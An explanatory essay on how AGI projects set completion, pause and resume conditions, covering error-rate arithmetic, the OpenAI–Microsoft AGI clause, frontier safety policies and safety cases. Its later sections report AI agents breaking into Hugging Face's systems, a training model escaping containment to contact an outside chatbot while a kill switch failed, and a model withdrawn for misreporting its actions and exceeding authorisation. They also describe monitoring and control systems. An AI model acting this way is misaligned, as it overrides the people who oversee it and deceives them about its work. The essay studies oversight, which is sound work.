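The team should record the milestone as missed and publish all three scores, even when someone suggests that short stories were always the real goal. It can then revise the route, perhaps by starting on long-term memory sooner, since the system does worse as the story gets longer. The team might also add a test in which the system can reread the story, to find out whether it forgot the facts or never understood them.

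A pass can also mislead a team. If the system matched the adults at every length, but the engineers then found that it did so by exploiting a habit of the writers, the team should report both facts, write a better milestone for the next system, and run the old system on that one too. Critics who raise the standard after a pass should also state in advance what result would satisfy them.

Some tests are wrong and need correcting, as the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified did. But a team tends to find the mistakes that lowered its score and overlook those that raised it, so it can ask whether it would have made the same correction if its system had passed. Someone who doesn't know which system gave which answer should review the disputed questions, and the team should then rescore every system, including the old ones.

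Before each test, the team should also write down what it will do after a good, middling or bad result. In the stories example, it might have decided to move two engineers to work on memory if the score on the longest stories was below 60 percent. A plan made beforehand is harder to change to suit the result, and the team doesn't need the test if it would do the same thing whatever the score.

OpenAI planned to collect feedback on its scale and might adjust the levels over time, according to the news site ForkLog. Revisions could improve a vague scale. But if OpenAI changes what "Agents" means after releasing an agent, it should publish both definitions and rate its old models on the new scale, so that readers can see whether the models improved or only the definitions changed.

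## Deciding that AGI has been reached

A team may revise its roadmap many times, but it needs a fixed rule for deciding when it has reached its goal. The household robot, for example, has to match adults on 30 chores drawn from a sealed list. That rule leaves open whether the tester may draw another set of chores if the robot falls one short, and whether the company may start selling robots the day after the test.

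A full completion condition states five things:

- The target, in words that two testers would apply in the same way.
- The evidence, which means the tests, the pass marks, and the exact version, harness and settings of the system.
- Who judges, who pays them, and who settles disputes.
- How often the developer may try, counting new versions of the system as well as repeat runs of the old one.
- What follows from a positive finding. The project might close, a funder might pay a prize, or a contract might end.

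How much error the team can tolerate depends on the consequences of a pass. A mistaken pass that leads only to a press release does little harm, but one that ends a contract worth billions could do a great deal. A pass alone shouldn't permit anyone to release the system, because tests of ability don't measure safety.

### How often the verdict will be wrong

Suppose the target requires ten capabilities, each with its own test, and a system must pass all ten. Each test wrongly fails a system that has the capability 5 percent of the time, and wrongly passes one that lacks it 5 percent of the time. The errors are independent. A fully qualified system then passes all ten with a probability of

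$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A team that had built AGI would get the wrong answer four times in ten, even though each test is right 95 percent of the time.

Now take a system that lacks one capability, such as lasting memory. It has to pass nine tests on merit and the memory test by luck:

$$0.95^{9} \times 0.05 \approx 0.03$$

A 3 percent risk may be acceptable for a single attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one false declaration is

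$$1 - (1 - 0.0315)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

This can happen without any cheating. If twenty companies each built a system without lasting memory, tested it once and reported the result honestly, there would still be an almost even chance that at least one would pass and announce AGI. If the companies that failed kept quiet, the public would see only the pass. Limiting each company to one attempt therefore isn't enough. Someone has to count attempts across the industry, or the rule has to be strict enough that a false pass stays unlikely even after many attempts.

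### Near misses and retakes

A qualified system fails at least one test so often that a team will want some allowance for bad luck. The form of that allowance matters a great deal:

| Rule | Qualified system passes | System lacking one capability passes | At least one false declaration in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests, no retakes | 60% | 3% | 47% |
| Any nine of the ten tests | 91% | 65% | Almost certain |
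| All ten, but a system that fails only one test may retake it once with fresh tasks | 90% | 8% | 79% |
| The retake rule, then a second pass on ten fresh tests under the same rule | 81% | 0.6% | 11% |
| All ten, no retakes, with 1% errors instead of 5% | 90% | 0.9% | 17% |

Accepting nine passes out of ten is a bad rule if all ten capabilities are essential, because a system without memory can fail the memory test and still be accepted. Allowing retakes helps a qualified system almost as much, but a system without memory would still have to pass the memory test by luck. Retakes do raise the number of false passes, so a team that allows them should also require a second full run before it declares success.

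More accurate tests make the right verdict more likely for both kinds of system. If errors come only from which tasks the tester happens to draw, reducing the error rate from 5 to 1 percent takes roughly twice as many tasks per test, but more tasks won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

The arithmetic also assumes that test results are independent, which can easily stop being true. If the tester reuses tasks, the developer can fix what went wrong last time without improving anything else. If tasks from all ten tests have leaked, the system may pass every test because it has already seen the tasks, and the true risk of a false pass will be far above 3 percent.

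Developers can also retake a test without calling it a retake. Live Science reports that a draft OpenAI gave to journalists before the GPT-6 Astra launch listed a score of 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the live site listed 99.9 percent. OpenAI also changed the model's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score.

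OpenAI may simply have changed the ARC-AGI-3 figure to the higher of two existing results. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored 98.6 percent at one level and 99.9 percent at another. The level hardly mattered with that harness, where the six scores average 98.3 percent. With the standard harness, the average is 45 percent and the best score is 62.7 percent. Reasoning effort probably explains much of the gap between the average and the best score, but a completion condition should still name the setting before anyone sees the scores.

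### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, billions of dollars depended on one completion condition for AGI. Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI needed money for computing and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

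The two companies therefore needed to know when that had happened. OpenAI's charter offered only its definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists difficulties such as putting an economic value on many jobs and measuring a system's performance before businesses have deployed it.

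In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had instead defined AGI by a sum of money. According to the documents it described, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test was the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned, applying it would have required a forecast. If a system had earned $5 billion, a judge would have had to decide whether it could earn the other $95 billion.

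Until October 2025, as TechRadar explains, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause. That month, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. A positive finding would have had several effects:

- OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would have lost the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
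- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030.

Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI.

The announcement was much more specific about these consequences than about the finding. It gave no pass mark, named no panel members, and set no limit on how often OpenAI could declare AGI. The panel's job was to verify a declaration, so OpenAI also controlled the timing.

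OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI early. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, it was paying Microsoft 20 percent of revenue, so a finding that AGI had been reached would have saved it $2 billion on every $10 billion the agreement covered. Microsoft had reason to resist that finding, although it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI and would have gained from any rise in the company's value.

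In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the agreement. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison inferred from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has to announce that it has reached AGI.

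Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed the change in September. When asked at the Astra launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause of the clause's end was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The cause was not a panel's failed attempt to recognise AGI. Still, two companies with a great deal at stake replaced a disputed event with fixed dates and a cap, which they could apply without agreeing on what AGI is. Other planners could do the same with any consequence that doesn't really depend on AGI.

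### Whether AGI has already arrived

Brockman ended the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best.

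OpenAI's obvious target is the one in its charter, a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, Brockman's evidence was that the models are solving mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for 100 years and that people can use them to speed up the economy and in their own lives. These results are impressive, but they don't show that the models outperform people at *most* such work.

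OpenAI's GDPval test, which measures performance on real occupational tasks, comes much closer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, covering 44 occupations, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run across several applications. OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the charter's target, though this evidence doesn't prove that Astra misses it, because a low score on a hard test can still beat most people.

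Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also calls Astra AGI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* adds that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, so by his account AGI came before Astra. Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

ARC Prize, which runs the test that produced Astra's most famous score, declines to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's target is a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently enough, but those games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real-world problems often have neither. ARC Prize said when it launched the test, before Astra's score, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

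ARC Prize also openly acknowledges that its researchers wrongly expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the machines could complete. The researchers are now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. But few people can do AI research, so a test of self-improvement could easily demand more than ARC Prize's own definition of AGI does. The foundation's position would be stronger if it stated which results would persuade it that the gap has closed.

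Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, also disputes that Astra is AGI. His target for AGI includes reliability comparable to a person's, and he has argued for years that language models make up facts and cope badly with situations unlike their training data. The figures partly support him. OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Live Science reports Artificial Analysis's figures as 51 percent, down from 92 percent. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but they differ so much that the two tests must measure different things. Anyone writing a completion condition that requires "reliability" would therefore have to specify which test to use.

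Some academics think AGI has already been reached. The 2026 *Nature* comment *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* uses the general intelligence of ordinary people as its standard, and ordinary people are neither perfect nor expert at everything. Its evidence is the range of things language models do well, from conversation to advanced mathematics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar case in 2023. They compared language models to ENIAC, an early electronic computer that was already general-purpose, though later machines far surpassed it.

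Claims that AGI has been reached often cite results on exams written for people. In Scientific American, Melanie Mitchell objects that these exams don't distinguish flexible learning from repeating training data. Her objection has weakened somewhat since 2024, because Astra did well in unfamiliar games where it could not recall the answers. The objection still applies to any claim that rests mainly on human exams.

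The academics have a reasonable case for the target they chose, because ordinary people are also unreliable and ignorant of most subjects. Their case is much weaker if the target includes retaining what one learns on the job, on which GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. Neither side is relying on a completion condition that set the target, the tests and the judge before the system existed. Testing Astra on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties against a proper human sample would tell us more than another record on a single benchmark.

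### Who should make the declaration

A developer knows its system best and can test it at any time, including in ways that outsiders can't. It also has a financial interest in the answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that OpenAI made its AGI claim ahead of a planned stock market listing, while cheaper Chinese models were making its valuation harder to justify. In other circumstances a developer might prefer to say nothing, for example if a declaration would bring new regulation. Now that the Microsoft clause has gone, OpenAI can suggest that AGI has arrived, and no one has the right to check.

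A panel can consider evidence that doesn't fit into a test, such as a year of the system's work in real offices. But it is hard to find people who understand the most advanced systems and have never worked for a developer, invested in one or taken its money. If each side appoints its own experts, the experts will probably disagree in the same way the sides do. Independent members may lean toward "no", because a mistaken "yes" would embarrass them in public, while few people would notice the opposite mistake.

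A panel's error rate is also unknown, because the panel may only ever give one verdict. The organisers could estimate the rate by giving members anonymous records of work, some from competent people and some from systems known to lack a capability, and counting how many they misclassify.

A public test lets everyone compete under the same rules and estimate how often the verdict will be wrong. It also gives developers a strong incentive to train for the test, look for the settings that give the highest scores and enter repeatedly. The organisation that runs it may be tempted to announce that the real test is the next one, because people pay less attention to a test that machines have beaten.

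A sensible arrangement gives each of them a limited job. The developer nominates the system, outside testers run tests under public rules with private tasks, and a panel decides only whether everyone followed the rules. The panel's members should receive the same fee whatever they decide, and publish their reasons. A usable completion condition might read:

The developer publicly registers each attempt and submits one fixed version of the system, including its harness and settings. An outside tester gives it ten private tests, one for each essential capability. If it fails only one, it may retake that test once with fresh tasks. If it passes all ten, a second tester repeats the process with ten new tests. Each developer may enter twice a year, and the testers publish every result. If both testers report a pass, the project is complete and its funding for new capabilities ends. Releasing the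 system requires separate approval.

With the 5 percent error rates assumed earlier, a qualified system would pass about 81 percent of the time. If ten developers each entered twice a year with a system that lacked one capability, the chance of a false declaration each year would be about 11 percent. A team that found this too high could require more accurate tests or allow fewer attempts, and it should set these rules before the first system enters.

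## Deciding when to pause, change course or give up

Most projects will have to decide whether to stop long before anyone tests whether their system is complete. A model may turn out to be dangerous, or an approach may stop improving. People make these decisions under pressure, often close to a release date, so it helps to write the rules for stopping beforehand. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are missing.

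A usable rule has six parts:

- The *trigger* is the kind of event or finding that brings the rule into play.
- The *measurement* is how the team would detect it.
- The *threshold* is how much of it is enough.
- The *decision-maker* is the person or group that has to act.
- The *action* is what stops, and what may carry on.
- The *conditions for resuming* are what the team must show before it restarts.

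The household robot's pause condition, under which the safety officer halts home trials if the robot ignores an order to stop, has four of these. But it has no measurement, and the trials resume once the fault is "fixed", which is not defined. The team could log every stop command in every home, and restart the trials only after the robot has obeyed 1,000 commands in a row in the laboratory. A robot that still ignored one command in 300 would have less than a 4 percent chance of passing this test.

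### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks three of these: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, and the policy is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

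In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a broad goal.

One of OpenAI's two tests for self-improvement is whether AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, there would be about three new generations of models before OpenAI could confirm that it should have halted. The other test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should give an earlier warning but is harder to measure.

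OpenAI runs automated tests first, then consults outside experts or runs longer studies where it needs more evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. These leaders decide whether to halt, and they are also responsible for the company's revenue. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

The condition for resuming is the weakest part. Read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt once it has *specified* good enough safeguards, although elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* was clearer. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk was "high" or below after safeguards, so the safeguards had to work first.

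OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, admit the change publicly, judge that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 it found that Astra might be Critical, and it was still planning a revision.

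### How early to start on safeguards

OpenAI also promised to begin work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold. A team can put a number on "appears likely" if it knows how fast the capability is growing.

Suppose a team measures a capability in task hours, as METR does with its time horizons. The capability doubles every four months, the team has set a limit of 32 hours, and the safeguards for going beyond that take six months to build. Six months is one and a half doublings, so work has to start when the system reaches

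$$32 \times 2^{-6/4} \approx 11.3 \text{ hours}$$

The limit still looks distant at that point, because the system has only about a third of the forbidden capability.

This assumes that the team measures the system continuously. If it tests only every three months, a system that scores just under 11.3 hours today will be at about 19 hours by the next test, with three months left before it reaches the limit. The team has to allow for the gap between tests as well as the building time, which makes nine months:

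$$32 \times 2^{-9/4} \approx 6.7 \text{ hours}$$

Small errors in the assumptions move the starting point a long way:

| Doubling time | Time to build safeguards | Start at, with continuous testing | Start at, with a test every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 months | 9 months | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 months | 9 months | 4 hours | 2 hours |

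A team that starts work on the safeguards late will have to pause. If it starts at 16 hours, four months before the 32-hour limit, it will have to pause at the limit for two months until the safeguards are ready. If it starts only at 32 hours, the pause will last six months.

In practice, capabilities also tend to jump when a developer finishes a new model. One model might score 6 hours and the next 20, and testing the new model only after training would be too late to start work on safeguards on time. So the team should forecast each model's score before training it, and start on safeguards if either the forecast or the latest result passes the starting point.

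### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an early version that paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". A model that reached a threshold needed the corresponding stronger protections, and Anthropic pledged to pause if they weren't in place. *Common Elements* describes such conditions for halting development as a shared feature of the policies it compares.

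That version had most of the six parts. The trigger was a dangerous capability without the matching protections, the measurement came from tests, and the pause would end once the protections were in place. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps instead.

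The change makes a pause depend on the state of the race as well as on the model. A lead is hard to measure because developers keep their best models private for months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If a "significant" lead means more than that, the condition would almost never apply.

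A company has some reason to drop a promise it expects to break, since outsiders may rely on it. But version 3.0 removed the old pledge for close races, where it mattered most because a developer is then most tempted to go ahead without safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which was a judgement made after the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then cleared the jobs one by one.

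In August OpenAI announced another pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was also holding back its largest planned training run.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A written rule therefore played a part, but OpenAI didn't follow it exactly. Instead of halting development, it let Astra work continue where the work met new security requirements, and it imposed new monitoring on models less capable than Astra, which the rule for Critical models didn't require.

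Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to use smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a system does what people intend. It didn't specify what results would count as passing. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, and OpenAI released it with restrictions that month. In November, OpenAI gave vetted customers a more specialised Critical model for finding security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In practice, a Critical rating has meant extra safeguards and a delay of weeks.

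OpenAI's rule for individual alerts is much more precise. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

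The next pause was also a judgement made after an escape. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the company alone decides whether that condition is met.

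Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a control system that OpenAI has since introduced. Before a model in a research job produces output, the software running it checks that the system permits it, so staff can stop the job within 35 seconds by withdrawing permission. Frontier research models also stop if the control system breaks down.

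Anthropic at first saw no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic would extend it if security progress by January was unsatisfactory.

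The five cases compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's Critical level | Anthropic before version 3.0 | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dangerous capability | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber skills | A model reached the internet | A higher standard for the next model |
| Measurement | Tests and expert studies | Tests | Tests of Astra, plus the attack | Monitoring | None that outsiders can check |
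| Threshold | Described in words | Described in words | Astra "may" be Critical | One escape | Anthropic's judgement |
| Decision-maker | Leadership, after advice | Anthropic, with its board and trust in high-risk cases | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Action | Halt development | Pause | Stop some training for two weeks, hold the largest run | Stop training the most capable models | Delay pretraining |
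| To resume | Specify safeguards | Have the safeguards | More evidence of alignment | Confidence in added safeguards | Satisfactory progress by January |
| Basis | Written rule | Written rule | Rule and judgement | Judgement after an incident | Judgement without an incident |

In each of the actual pauses, a company decided both to pause and when to resume. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Developers could answer the complaint by giving an outside evaluator their training schedule before any pause and letting the evaluator confirm what stopped and when it restarted.

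The record also makes it hard to say that written rules cause pauses. Anthropic delayed a model nine months after giving up its pledge, while OpenAI applied its rule loosely. A written rule does give outsiders a way to object when a company doesn't pause.

### A safety case before each run

Pause rules normally allow training to continue until someone finds a danger. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed reversing that default by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries already use safety cases to decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI treats a full safety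 case as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team argues that its methods won't teach the model to misbehave, that the model can't escape its test environment, and that monitoring would catch it if it tried.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
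3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, an unanswered priority alert pauses the run automatically. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

This rule is better than the one for Critical models because it names the reviewers and lets each of them stop a run. It still has no numerical threshold, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a separate safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

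Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a version in which outside auditors review a company's safety case before deployment. He thinks it would slow companies too late. A company could also develop dangerous methods and have them stolen without deploying anything. Requiring the review before training would partly address these problems, but it wouldn't help with methods that the company discovers in smaller experiments.

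His other objection, which is harder to meet, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement under strong pressure to approve, and might endorse dangerous projects. A dissent report helps when the training team has made an honest mistake, but less when everyone with a veto wants the model, so at least one reviewer should work for another organization.

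### If one developer stops

The usual objection to pausing is that it gives the lead to whoever continues. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that the industry must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He also argued that a developer who refuses to build AI may leave it to authoritarian states. In his second essay, he called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

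How long a company can pause without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. A company three months ahead loses about half its lead if it pauses for six weeks. If it pauses for six months, as the team in the lead-time example would after starting at 32 hours, it ends up three months behind. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so if they all paused for six months, they could lose between half and all of that lead. This is a good reason to start work on safeguards early, when no one has to pause development for them.

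The objection depends on rivals continuing at the same speed and being unable to steal the leader's work. A company with weak security may lose its lead to theft however fast it trains its models, and Anthropic delayed its model partly to prevent theft. A lead also helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead would last. His plan depends on other countries responding to a pause by negotiating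 rather than using it to catch up, and nobody can know beforehand which they would do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is useful for anyone who makes the race objection, since they should be working for an agreement if they answer yes and defending their other reasons for continuing if they answer no. Amodei gives two other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain that belief, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

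Within one country, a law would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would let regulators block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Amodei doesn't suggest values for the capability thresholds, which are the most difficult part of the rule to write.

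In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

This "stop and assist" clause is unusual because it would end a race by reducing the number of competitors. But OpenAI named no one to judge whether a rival is value-aligned, and the trigger is a forecast. If one forecaster gave a rival a 40 percent chance of success and another gave it 60 percent, only the second forecast would trigger the clause. The rival would also have to want the help. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, even though its competitors say they care about safety and some may, by their own account, have been within two years of AGI.

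In 2017 and 2018, GoodAI, the Czech company with the architecture and curriculum roadmaps, studied how such a race might unfold, using workshops and a public competition for ways to avoid one. Its concerns included developers neglecting safety procedures or breaking agreements to deploy sooner, and only a few people sharing the benefits if someone succeeded. A pause condition might prevent the first problem if it bound every developer, but it would not address the second, which needs an agreement on who owns the result.

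Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would stop short of building AGI. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that systems with one or two of these can be powerful tools that people still control, while a system with all three could replace people and eventually escape their control. If he is right, a country that wins the race to AGI gains nothing, because the AI would end up with the power.

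Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run a model. Computation is easier to measure than autonomy, and officials could check it by tracking the supply of specialised chips. But better methods produce more capability from the same computation, so a cap that is safe today may not be safe in five years. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which track the danger more closely but depend on tests that can become outdated as developers build more capable models. A cautious regulator could use both and stop a run that exceeded either.

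A planner who accepts Aguirre's argument would have to change the roadmap's target. They could aim for expert-level tools in medicine or engineering, and treat a system that scores highly on all three of his properties as a reason to stop.

### When an approach has failed

Dropping a single model is much easier than dropping an approach. In September 2026 OpenAI changed course without giving up on its method when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what they had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI regarded the cancellation as separate from the training pause and hoped to use the same base model for further training.

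Deciding that a whole approach has failed is difficult because a slow approach also misses its milestones. Suppose two teams are building the household robot. Each spends $2 million a quarter, and the target is 80 percent on chores the robot has never seen. (The figures are invented.)

| Quarter | Team A, practised chores | Team A, unseen chores | Team B, practised chores | Team B, unseen chores |
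|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 70% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 82% | 42% |
| 4 | 55% | 35% | 90% | 44% |

Both teams missed their milestone, which was to score 50 percent on unseen chores by the end of the year. Team B is ahead and would give the better demonstration. But its robot has gained 40 points on practised chores and only 14 on unseen ones, so most of what it learns doesn't transfer.

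The cost of each gain tells the same story. Team A pays $400,000 for each point on unseen chores and has paid the same in every quarter since the first. At that rate it will reach the target in nine more quarters. Team B paid $250,000 a point, then $500,000, then $1 million. Its gains of 8, 4 and 2 points are halving, and if that continues, all its future gains will add up to

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2 \text{ points}$$

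Its score would level off at 46 percent however much money it spent. Team A is slow, and Team B has probably failed.

Four results are too few to rule out that a new idea could restart Team B's progress. The funders might therefore write: "If the cost of a point on unseen chores doubles twice in a row, the team has six months to gain five points, as measured by an outside tester. If it doesn't, funding for this approach ends and the team publishes its results. Anyone may then apply to reopen the work by explaining what has changed."

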